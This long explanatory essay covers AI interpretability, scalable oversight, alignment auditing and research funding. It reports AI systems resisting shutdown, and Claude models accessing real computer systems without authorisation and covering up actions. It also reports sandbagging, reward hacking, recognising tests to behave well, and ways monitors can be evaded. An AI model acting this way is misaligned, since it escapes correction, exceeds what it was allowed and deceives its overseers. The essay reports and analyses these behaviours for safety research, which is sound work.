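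Researchers at DeepMind can still follow their curiosity, but they start with the simplest method and try to check after about two weeks whether they have found something that works on a task. In one case, while solving maths problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when its instructions said to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. After they added a line saying that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network.

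Correctly predicting the effect of a small change is good evidence for an explanation, but only for the cases tested. The team acknowledges that Palisade, a research group, found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

Proxy tasks are also subject to Goodhart's law, as *balancing rigor and utility a review of a pragmatic vision* warns while broadly endorsing the change. Nanda and colleagues themselves give the example of a lie detector that could do perfectly on a test by catching models that write "I should lie now", but miss every model that deceives people more carefully.

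The team changed its approach for two reasons. It wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and it thinks very capable AI could plausibly arrive in two to five. It also believes that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps that people can test. Either reason would justify some of the change, so someone who expects AI to develop slowly could still agree with much of it. The team calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't want everyone to abandon it, but mainly argues that the next researcher to enter the field would do more good elsewhere. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were already taking this more practical approach.

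### Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score

DeepMind's main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model, and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. Sonnet 4.5 was much better than earlier models at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one.

A team led by Jack Lindsey found a way to reduce this recognition. They used a *steering vector*, a pattern of activity that researchers add to or subtract from a model's own while it is running:

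1. Give the model a prompt along the lines of "you're in a test" and record the activity inside it.
2. Do the same with a prompt along the lines of "you are talking to a real user".
3. Subtract the second recording from the first, which leaves a pattern roughly corresponding to "this is a test".
4. Run the alignment tests again, subtracting some multiple of that pattern from the model's activity as it works.

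With the pattern removed, Sonnet misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

The 0% score that had seemed excellent news fails DeepMind's test of a good proxy, because a misaligned model that always recognised it was being tested would also score 0%. Success at suppressing that recognition is more informative. The researchers ultimately want to suppress it in more capable models that don't exist yet, and a current model that recognises tests without having been trained to was one of the best substitutes available.

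The 8% isn't Sonnet's true rate of misbehaviour either, because the steering only partly removed the model's recognition of tests, and Nanda and colleagues call today's alignment tests highly contrived. They also suggest that Sonnet might never have misbehaved by itself, and that the pattern might have happened to include something related to misconduct, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour. They don't believe this happened. One way to check is to subtract unrelated patterns of the same size and see whether misbehaviour rises as much.

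DeepMind's team draws a larger lesson from the fact that the researchers understood Sonnet very incompletely and the best method required just two prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had hoped would give them cleaner versions of such patterns, did no better despite years of work. But people who want full understanding worry about the same facts, because if no one knows exactly why the subtraction works, no one can predict which future model it will fail on.

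### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, made this argument four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, writing in a personal capacity. He compares shallow methods to fixing a program by changing settings until it works again. The fix may hold for years or break the next day. Someone who knows why the fix works can better predict which changes will break it. Very capable AI will probably look quite different from today's models, so Gao wants knowledge that will still apply to it. He thinks knowledge of mechanisms is more likely to carry over than tricks.

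He also disputes the claim that progress toward full understanding can't be measured. Researchers can test whether an explanation is right by substituting it for the thing it explains. In one test, they replace a feature's real activity with what a person would predict from a written description of it, then see whether the model still performs well. *Causal scrubbing* checks an explanation of a whole *circuit*, a group of parts that together produce some behaviour. The explanation implies that certain details of the input don't matter to certain parts, so researchers replace those parts' activity with their activity on other inputs that differ only in those details. If the explanation is correct and complete, the model's behaviour shouldn't change.

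Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests Gao knows of. He finds this reassuring because researchers haven't run out of ways to measure progress. They use weaker tests for now and will move to stronger ones as their methods improve.

Nobody can mistake a score of zero for success, which is an advantage over the reconstruction scores. But researchers can't use it to decide which of two methods to drop, because both score zero. They have to go back to the weaker tests, where they face DeepMind's question about what a somewhat better score is worth. Gao also sees a problem with incentives, because a researcher who adopts a stricter test may do better work and report a result that looks no more impressive than the last one. He hopes the field will learn to value rigour more, though he doesn't say how it would persuade hiring committees and reviewers to do so.

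His best evidence is that the explanations have become much simpler. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model works out who receives something in a sentence such as "John gave a drink to Mary". Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit used over 1,500 of them, and it left the model's other main type of layer unexplained. Gao's team has since explained behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Its test was also slightly stricter, because the team replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with an average over all kinds of text instead of only examples of the task.

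Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair. His team trained new models with very few connections to make them easier to explain, whereas the 2022 researchers studied an existing model. He expects that the method could be extended to existing models, and hopes first for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. Studying that might teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. These goals give the program milestones that outsiders could recognise, although GPT-1 is tiny by current standards.

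One commenter under the essay doubted that any number of such steps would lead to full understanding, because answering even one question about a model with certainty requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer, which takes detailed knowledge of the whole network. Real models also contain parts that compensate when others stop working, which makes experiments hard to interpret. The commenter also questioned why researchers should call the work ambitious if they settle for answers that are only more reliable than before. Another commenter, who supported Gao, suggested calling an approach promising if it could lead somewhere with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of help from AI. DeepMind's team is willing to wait about that long for results, but it wants evidence along the way that the approach is working.

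### Newton, Galileo and planning for impact

Commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to its whole style of reasoning. He thinks that people who choose projects by their expected impact, their own comparative advantage and a ten-year deadline will miss the most important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. Ngo complained that much of AI safety had stopped trying to solve the main problem and was making marginal improvements around it.

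Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from marginal improvements, and that people who believe such improvements can substantially reduce the danger from AI should therefore usually prefer them. He objected that Ngo had written as if everyone agreed that only a deep theory of intelligence would help.

Both men could be right about the history if most progress is marginal and a few rare discoveries account for much of the value. But Newton and Darwin, like winners of scientific prizes, are poor evidence of what the average curious researcher achieves.

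Ngo later said he regretted the word "marginalist" and separated engineering from science. Engineers might make models safer without anyone being sure beforehand that they had succeeded, whereas a successful scientific approach would let people know in advance. Shah agreed that his kind of work might prevent a catastrophe without anyone knowing beforehand that it would, but thought it valuable anyway. Ngo considers that relying on luck. Shah's work is very valuable if AI companies will build powerful systems whether or not anyone can vouch for them, but researchers have more reason to pursue the science if governments or companies would wait for the proof of safety it might provide.

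Another commenter questioned whether curiosity deserved so much trust, since curious researchers had also helped create the AI systems people were now worried about.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes its case through the history of lenses. David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, recalls that Venetian craftsmen in 1600 put them to practical use in excellent spectacles. In 1609 Galileo built a telescope and showed the Venetian Senate that he could see ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and the senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was nothing of practical use to see, and found moons orbiting Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to learn what thinking is, because researchers can take a second kind of intelligence apart and inspect every piece.

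A reader pointed out that Galileo was not just idly curious, since he was already working on the dispute over whether the Earth goes round the Sun and hoped the telescope might help settle it. Bau agreed and revised the text. The corrected story partly supports both camps. Galileo pursued a question with no practical use, but the market for spectacles had produced the lenses and the Senate was paying for the ships. He also got an answer quickly, so the story is little help in deciding whether to fund someone who has searched for ten years and found nothing.

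*the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the two approaches won't coexist as peacefully as DeepMind hopes, because once researchers can get credit for results on tasks, task work will crowd out work on understanding. This resembles John Wentworth's story about researchers who drift towards tractable problems, and it is just as hard to test. But DeepMind's team did propose to judge ambitious work by how much it helps with tasks, which would put Gao's six-channel circuits at a disadvantage for now.

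### Goodfire's claim that the neurons were readable all along

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the problem sparse autoencoders were meant to solve had mostly been a misunderstanding. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. After going back to that evidence, he concluded that he and his colleagues had misread it.

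According to MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars was responding to a V shape in both. He also blames the old image model's design for the incoherent neurons in its last layers. When he trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with later design improvements, he found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

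He thinks most neurons in language models that seem to do unrelated things started with a single job and expanded from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The combination would baffle someone who hadn't watched the neuron develop.

If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly and don't need a second network to untangle them. This would remove the reconstruction problem, because a description in terms of the network's own neurons leaves nothing out. Researchers would still have to show that their descriptions of the neurons are correct.

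*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study published in November, tested this on a recent open model. The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the model's main layers, which increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model's predictions depend mostly on a few strong signals at any moment. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

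That figure sounds better than it is, because most neurons rarely fire strongly. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages that make it fire and 95% of those that don't. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would pick out 95 of the 100 that make the neuron fire, but also 4,995 that don't, so only about 2% of its choices would be right.

The study's other tests are more demanding. The researchers disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activity with what a model predicted from the description, which is close to one of the tests Gao recommends. This reversed 73% of the repairable damage. They also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words and parts of words). Both results are good evidence that the descriptions capture something real about single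 neurons. But small errors could add up if someone replaced thousands of neurons at once, and a list of what each neuron does doesn't explain how they work together. Neuroscientists similarly found that the worm's wiring diagram didn't explain how its neurons work together.

Estimates of how much researchers understand now differ enormously:

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI project, 2023 | Neurons that were interpretable, by its most generous measure | about 1.7% |
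| Anthropic study, 2023 | Median neuron's score on a scale from 0 to 14 | 0 |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Neurons with one main job* | about 90% |
| Jacob Hilton, Alignment Research Center, 2026 | Inner workings of the best models that researchers understand | less than 0.01% |

\* Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately.

Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, because a researcher might be able to say what most neurons respond to without being able to explain more than a tiny fraction of what the model does with them. Cammarata warns that his percentage depends on what he counts as "one thing", and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising the MIT Technology Review report, gives Hilton's estimate and reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University more harshly called the essay little more than a hunch. Without an agreed measure,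 enthusiasts and sceptics can study the same neurons and disagree about whether the field is nearly finished or has barely begun.

The claim also has commercial value. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's income doesn't depend on full understanding, however. The company sells interpretability tools, and its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating to earn a reward in training, which they would do even if Cammarata is wrong about neurons.

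### Anthropic turns to monitoring

Anthropic's team had done more than almost any other to promote the goal of full understanding. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey, whose team had steered Sonnet 4.5, announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now focuses on research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on some basic science about how models think and how training shapes them.

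Most of his reasons concern events outside the laboratory. People have caught many problems by reading what a model writes while it reasons, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, people will need to look at models' internal activity to catch problems that the written reasoning no longer shows.

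The company also has incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. To explain such an incident, investigators often need to know what the model was representing internally when it acted, and the public wants an answer within weeks. Lindsey adds that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so the team hopes to learn to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour in new situations.

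The difficulty of the original goal also played a part. Lindsey says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to reach, while translating a model's activity into ordinary language is going well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a tool that does this translation with two copies of the model. One turns a snapshot of activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activity is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the original activity.

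The researchers measured how well this autoencoder reconstructs its input, as with earlier ones, but they also tested it on tasks. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In a separate experiment, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and agents with the tool did better than those without it. The agents with the tool could succeed even without access to the model's training data, so they weren't relying on the kind of text search that had weakened the earlier test.

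The descriptions may still be wrong, because the training requires only that the second copy can rebuild the activity from them. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that a reader can't trace which part of the activity produced a given statement, and that the tool may invent thoughts the model never had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods, which is reasonable for an audit but harder to do for every conversation a company monitors.

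Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its models in production, though Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They could become less reliable if developers train models to avoid setting off a monitor, or keep choosing versions that don't set it off, because the resulting models may have bad intentions the monitor can't detect. The commenter who proposed a ten-year horizon gave this risk as a reason to continue the ambitious work. Someone who understood the mechanism behind a warning could correct the cause, and would have less need to train the model until the warning stopped.

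## Testing oversight for AI systems that do not exist yet

Anthropic built its monitoring tools for models that people already use, while researchers working on *scalable oversight* are preparing for models that outperform the people supervising them. A programmer who reviews a hundred lines written by an AI system can usually tell whether the code does what the user asked. Nobody could do that for a million lines too complicated to follow. If a company trained the system on a reviewer's guesses, it would be rewarding the system for writing code that looks right, even when the code is wrong.

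AI systems already outperform most specialists in parts of mathematics, but computers can check their proofs. No system yet outperforms everyone at nearly everything, including work that nobody can check. To prepare for overseeing such a system, researchers give a present-day model a supervisor who knows less than it does, on a task where someone else has the correct answers. They can then use those answers to score the supervision. The score is a proxy milestone, and its value depends on how closely the experiment resembles the future problem.

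### People supervising a model that knows more than they do

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching*, an experiment with a model that is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without consulting the experts or anything they have written. The experts join only at the end, to grade the result. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model that has absorbed both good research and misinformation. They could ask the same question in many ways and keep only the answers that stay consistent. Doctors would then grade the advice.

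*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experiment of this kind. If graders find that the non-experts have fooled themselves, researchers can revise the method and try again, which they may not be able to do after a failure in the real world. The researchers hope to find methods that work on the first attempt, so that people can use them on tasks where no expert is good enough to grade the answers.

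The participants chatted with an AI assistant while answering 100 multiple-choice questions. One group answered specialised exam questions. The other had five minutes to answer each question about a story of about 5,000 words, which was too little time to read it. An existing answer key took the place of the experts. People with the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than without it.

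The experiment was small, with five people in each group, and the researchers dropped one person from each for doing too well without help. Those two beat the model, scoring 84% and 89% unaided, against 57% and 49% for the others. Dropping them fits the design, since someone who knows more than the model isn't a non-expert, but it leaves four people per task.

The assistant also had no reason to mislead anyone. Bowman and colleagues suggest using the same design to test debates in which AI systems argue before a human judge. A model that has to defend a wrong answer must make the best case it can, so even a well-behaved model gives the judge practice against a capable deceiver.

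Sandwiching tasks also go out of date. Today's best models answer such exam questions better than most specialists do, so researchers need tasks where experts still know more. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts tell a model in everyday language what software they want, and the model writes a requirements document. The researchers measure how close the document comes to what an expert supervisor would achieve. They don't grade the finished program, because reviewing a large program takes considerable expertise and coding errors could hide whether the model had understood the user. This task is much closer to real work than a multiple-choice exam, but it's harder to grade, and grading will get harder as models improve.

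### A weak model teaching a strong one

A team at OpenAI replaced the non-experts with a small AI model, which made the experiments faster and cheaper. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. It gets some of them wrong.
2. Train a large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to estimate the best it can do.

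They call the small model the weak supervisor, the model from step 2 the student and the result of step 3 the ceiling. Their main measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student gets 72%. The student has recovered (72 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 0.6, of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the supervisor's mistakes.

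It's surprising that a student model can beat its supervisor, because training rewards it for copying the supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues think that the large student model already has much of the ability it needs, and that the labels mainly specify which task to do. For example, a model that can write complicated code can probably also judge, to some extent, whether the code follows the user's instructions.

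In most of the 2023 experiments the students did beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | about 25% with the smallest supervisor and largest student | rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised this to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but over 40% when the two models were close in size | training a series of models, each supervising a slightly larger one |
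| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | about 10% | first training the student on chatbot text, which added 10 to 20 points |

The last task has the most direct use, because companies train chatbots with the help of a *reward model*, which predicts how people would rate an answer. The researchers measured the reward models' accuracy but didn't use them to train a chatbot. Goodhart's law suggests that a chatbot in training would tend to learn to give answers that the reward model rates too highly, so even a high score on this task could overstate how well the reward model would work in training.

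The measure also needs careful interpretation. In the example above, the student still makes 28 mistakes in every 100 answers, when it could make 20. If poor training had left the ceiling model at only 76%, the same student would appear to have recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Later researchers kept the three steps and the formula, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) did, so their methods can be compared. But they have found reasons to doubt that good scores will carry over to much stronger models. In *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), which used image recognition, the share of the gap recovered fell steadily as the supervisor became weaker relative to the student, whereas larger students had recovered more on the language questions in 2023. Extrapolating to a model far beyond human ability can therefore give opposite answers depending on the task.

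*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used mathematical analysis to trace the method's main limits to the quality of the supervisor and to what the training rewards. It also warned that a student that trains for too long learns its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues had seen this happen when the supervisor was much weaker than the student. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen every example once. Stopping the training at its peak would have helped, but they could identify the peak only by checking against the correct answers.

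The 2025 paper also proved, for one kind of prediction problem and under certain assumptions, that the student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. This could be useful because people can measure disagreement without knowing which one is right. They would still need a way to tell whether the assumptions hold for a model they can't grade.

### Where the imitation may fail

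Burns and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments differ from the future problem. Their large models had learned from human-written text, much of which probably covered the tasks in the experiments. A future model may contain knowledge that nobody has written down, which could be harder to draw out. As a partial check, they had an image classifier from 2012 supervise a newer model trained on unlabeled pictures. The newer model did much better than its supervisor, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on the stronger model having trained on people's answers.

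Burns and colleagues also worried about the kind of mistakes a supervisor makes. Larger students copied fewer of the small model's errors, but a future model could find a human supervisor's errors much easier to copy, because large models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and get very good at predicting what people will say. It would then give the answer a person would believe instead of the one its own information supports, which is the problem the Alignment Research Center described with its tampered camera. They suggested a test in which schoolchildren of about eight supervise today's strongest models. If the results resembled those with small models as supervisors, there would be less reason to worry about this difference.

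A third difference is that a future model may recognise the test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. OpenAI noted in 2023 that its methods assumed models couldn't detect and undermine their supervision during training. A student model that recovers 90% of the gap on questions people can grade might behave differently on questions they can't grade, where nobody could calculate the score.

### Auditors looking for a planted objective

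In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test similar to LIGO's fake signal by planting a hidden aim in a model. The aim was to do whatever the model believed a reward model would score highly, even when this didn't help the user. The researchers first trained it on documents describing flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. It also began exploiting other flaws that were only described in the documents, which suggests it had learned the general aim and not just a few habits.

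Four teams then examined the model, and three found the aim. Those three searched its training data, used interpretability tools and got it to write in a voice other than the assistant's. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but had no access to its inner workings or training data, did not find the aim.

The game gave good evidence that auditors with enough access can find an aim of this kind in several ways. It gave much weaker evidence about aims that arise by accident, which may be vaguer and harder to find by searching the training data. LIGO's analysts knew that their data might contain no planted signal, but all four teams in the game examined the same altered model, so the researchers couldn't measure how often auditors would wrongly report a sinister aim in a model that had none.

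*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. One team trained some models to sandbag, and another tried to tell them apart from honest models that were doing their best. Including the honest models made the auditors' job harder. They couldn't reliably identify the sandbaggers, partly because some of these imitated a weaker model well. Further training brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in performance didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

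### OpenAI's four-year deadline

Burns and colleagues belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team. *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced that the company would solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, confirmed in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that this meant by mid-2027.

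The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then run it on a huge scale to do the rest of the work. To test its methods, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether it could detect the worst kinds of misalignment. OpenAI also said that a solution would have to include evidence that convinced other researchers. A date and a standard of proof would at least have let outsiders judge whether the team had succeeded.

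The budget was less clear. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, "over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to one person familiar with the team, the company never explained whether this meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or a small amount at first and most of it at the end. The difference is large. If a company's computing power doubled every year, 5% of the 2023 amount would be only about 0.6% of the total in the fourth year.

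Half a dozen sources told Kahn that, by any of these readings, the team got far less than it had been promised. OpenAI reviewed computing budgets every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. Most of the sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

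Sutskever left in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people, ten months into its planned four years. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions, but Leike's public complaint supports their account.

The team ended before anyone knew whether its plan would work. Its weak-to-strong experiments had given encouraging results within six months, and no failed experiment caused the closure. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said safety work needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean the company would focus on testing models in development and put less effort into theories about how to make future models safe.

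### Catching misalignment and trying again

Samuel Bowman, who had led the sandwiching experiment, made a fuller case for testing and correction in 2025. In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, he compares it to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers don't need to know how to align a model on the first attempt if they can reliably notice a failure and try again:

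1. Train the model with existing methods.
2. Audit it repeatedly during training, using many different techniques.
3. If an audit turns up a warning sign, look for the probable cause, go back to an earlier stage and retrain.
4. Once the model passes, release it gradually and keep monitoring it.

Bowman doubts that researchers will understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a given attempt at it will work. His plan assumes that developers will reach a model with no warning signs after fairly few rounds, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. He concedes that developers following this plan would largely give up on making confident, principled arguments for safety.

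His main evidence is that researchers had seen almost no cases of accidental misalignment that thorough testing clearly couldn't have caught. He also cites the auditing game, though he notes that its conditions were relatively favourable. He describes an early success in which Anthropic found partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheating on coding tasks and partly fixed the problem by changing the training.

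The second assumption depends heavily on whether the tests fail independently. Suppose a developer has six tests, each of which catches half of all misaligned models, and that aligned models always pass. If the tests are independent, a misaligned model passes all six only once in 64 attempts. If they share a blind spot, so that any model that fools one fools them all, it passes half the time. The developer keeps retraining until a model passes. The chance that this model is misaligned is:

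| | Half of attempts produce an aligned model | One attempt in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| Six independent tests | 1.5% | 12% |
| Six tests with the same blind spot | 33% | 82% |

Bowman expects about half a dozen good tests to be enough, because to pass them all a model would have to hide its intentions in both its written reasoning and its internal activity, and also tell real opportunities to misbehave from staged ones. But a model that can recognise tests could defeat every test of behaviour, and the developer would then have to rely on tests of its internal activity.

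The table also treats each retraining as a fresh attempt. In practice, repeated retraining can favour models whose problems the tests miss, the same risk that Anthropic's monitors face. Bowman thinks excellent versions of all the tests might stay reliable through thousands of rounds of retraining, but a developer with only two or three of them could go wrong after a handful of rounds.

Bowman proposes the plan only for early systems that are roughly as capable as human experts. He expects both assumptions to start failing for models that reason much better than people, and hopes that by then AI systems will do much of the safety research. The Superalignment team had also planned to align an automated researcher first and leave the harder problem to it. Bowman's plan therefore delays the need for scalable oversight without removing it.

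Anthropic's own incidents in 2026 were a hard test of this approach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August, when it was gathering transcripts for METR and noticed a batch it had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

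Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both faults in its published reports on earlier models but hadn't corrected them. Bowman's plan depends on both detecting faults and correcting them.

The models' false belief that they were in a simulation may explain part of their behaviour, but probably not all of it. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorised actions. When the institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked no less often.

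Developers also have an interest in how people interpret such evidence, and a warning sign is useful only if the developer treats it as one. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the complaints of Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, who objected that the company had told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later backed away from this claim, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

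### Low risk for a temporary reason

Anthropic also publishes estimates of how dangerous its models are. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of misaligned models contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited capabilities.

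Less than a year later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered much more capable models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's guide to the document, notes that the company raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from any misalignment. One limitation it listed was that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

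In October 2026, METR's reviewers (Jurkovic and colleagues) gave a qualified endorsement. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version.

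Their judgement therefore offers little support for the bumpers approach. A company with poor alignment methods could earn the same low rating as long as its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Limited capability also becomes a weaker reason for reassurance with each new model, whereas better oversight would remain useful.

METR had much more access for its next review, which examined the risk that AI would speed up AI research itself. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found that those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether models could speed up AI research had also stopped being informative, because the models had reached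 the top of the scale. Evaluators were running out of tests that models still failed, which they need to show that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability.

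## How such fields get money, people and credibility

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team before anyone could tell whether the team's plan would work. Research that pays off late needs a funder who will keep supporting it through years of failure, and economists have studied what such a funder should reward.

### Paying for late success

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, modelled a worker who has two periods of work and can choose between a familiar method and a new one. The new method is less likely to work at the first attempt, but a success would suggest that it is better than the familiar one. Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time. The new one either always succeeds or never does, and there is a 40% chance that it always does. A worker who uses the familiar method twice can expect one success. A worker who tries the new method, and goes back to the familiar one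 if it fails, can expect

0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1 successes

The new method is therefore worth trying, even though it will probably fail the first time.

An employer who can't see which method the worker picked has to encourage the new one by paying for results. In this example, the possible results have these probabilities:

| First period | Second period | Familiar method twice | New method first |
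|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 25% | 40% |
| Success | Failure | 25% | 0% |
| Failure | Success | 25% | 30% |
| Failure | Failure | 25% | 30% |

Under Manso's best contract for encouraging new methods, someone who succeeds early and then fails earns less than someone who fails early and then succeeds, and may even earn less than someone who fails twice. In the model, only workers who stay with the familiar method succeed and then fail, so a bonus for early success would partly reward them for staying. But workers can also do nothing, and those who do will usually fail twice too, so the contract has to offer a good reward for late success.

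The employer must also commit to the contract in advance and give workers prompt feedback so that they can drop bad ideas. Threatening to fire workers discourages idleness but also pushes them towards the familiar method. Ederer and Manso tested the main prediction in a laboratory by paying some people a share of the profits from only the second half of the experiment. These people explored more and were more likely to discover a new strategy than people paid a fixed wage or a share of profits from the whole experiment.

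Manso's worker learns something from the first failure, but nobody learns anything when a long shot like Project B has no result in year 3. A funder can tolerate early failure in such a project, but needs some other measure of progress to give useful feedback.

### Two ways to fund a biologist

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammals. He put nearly all his effort into the third anyway, knowing that failure would probably end his funding. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." The method later won him a share of a Nobel Prize.

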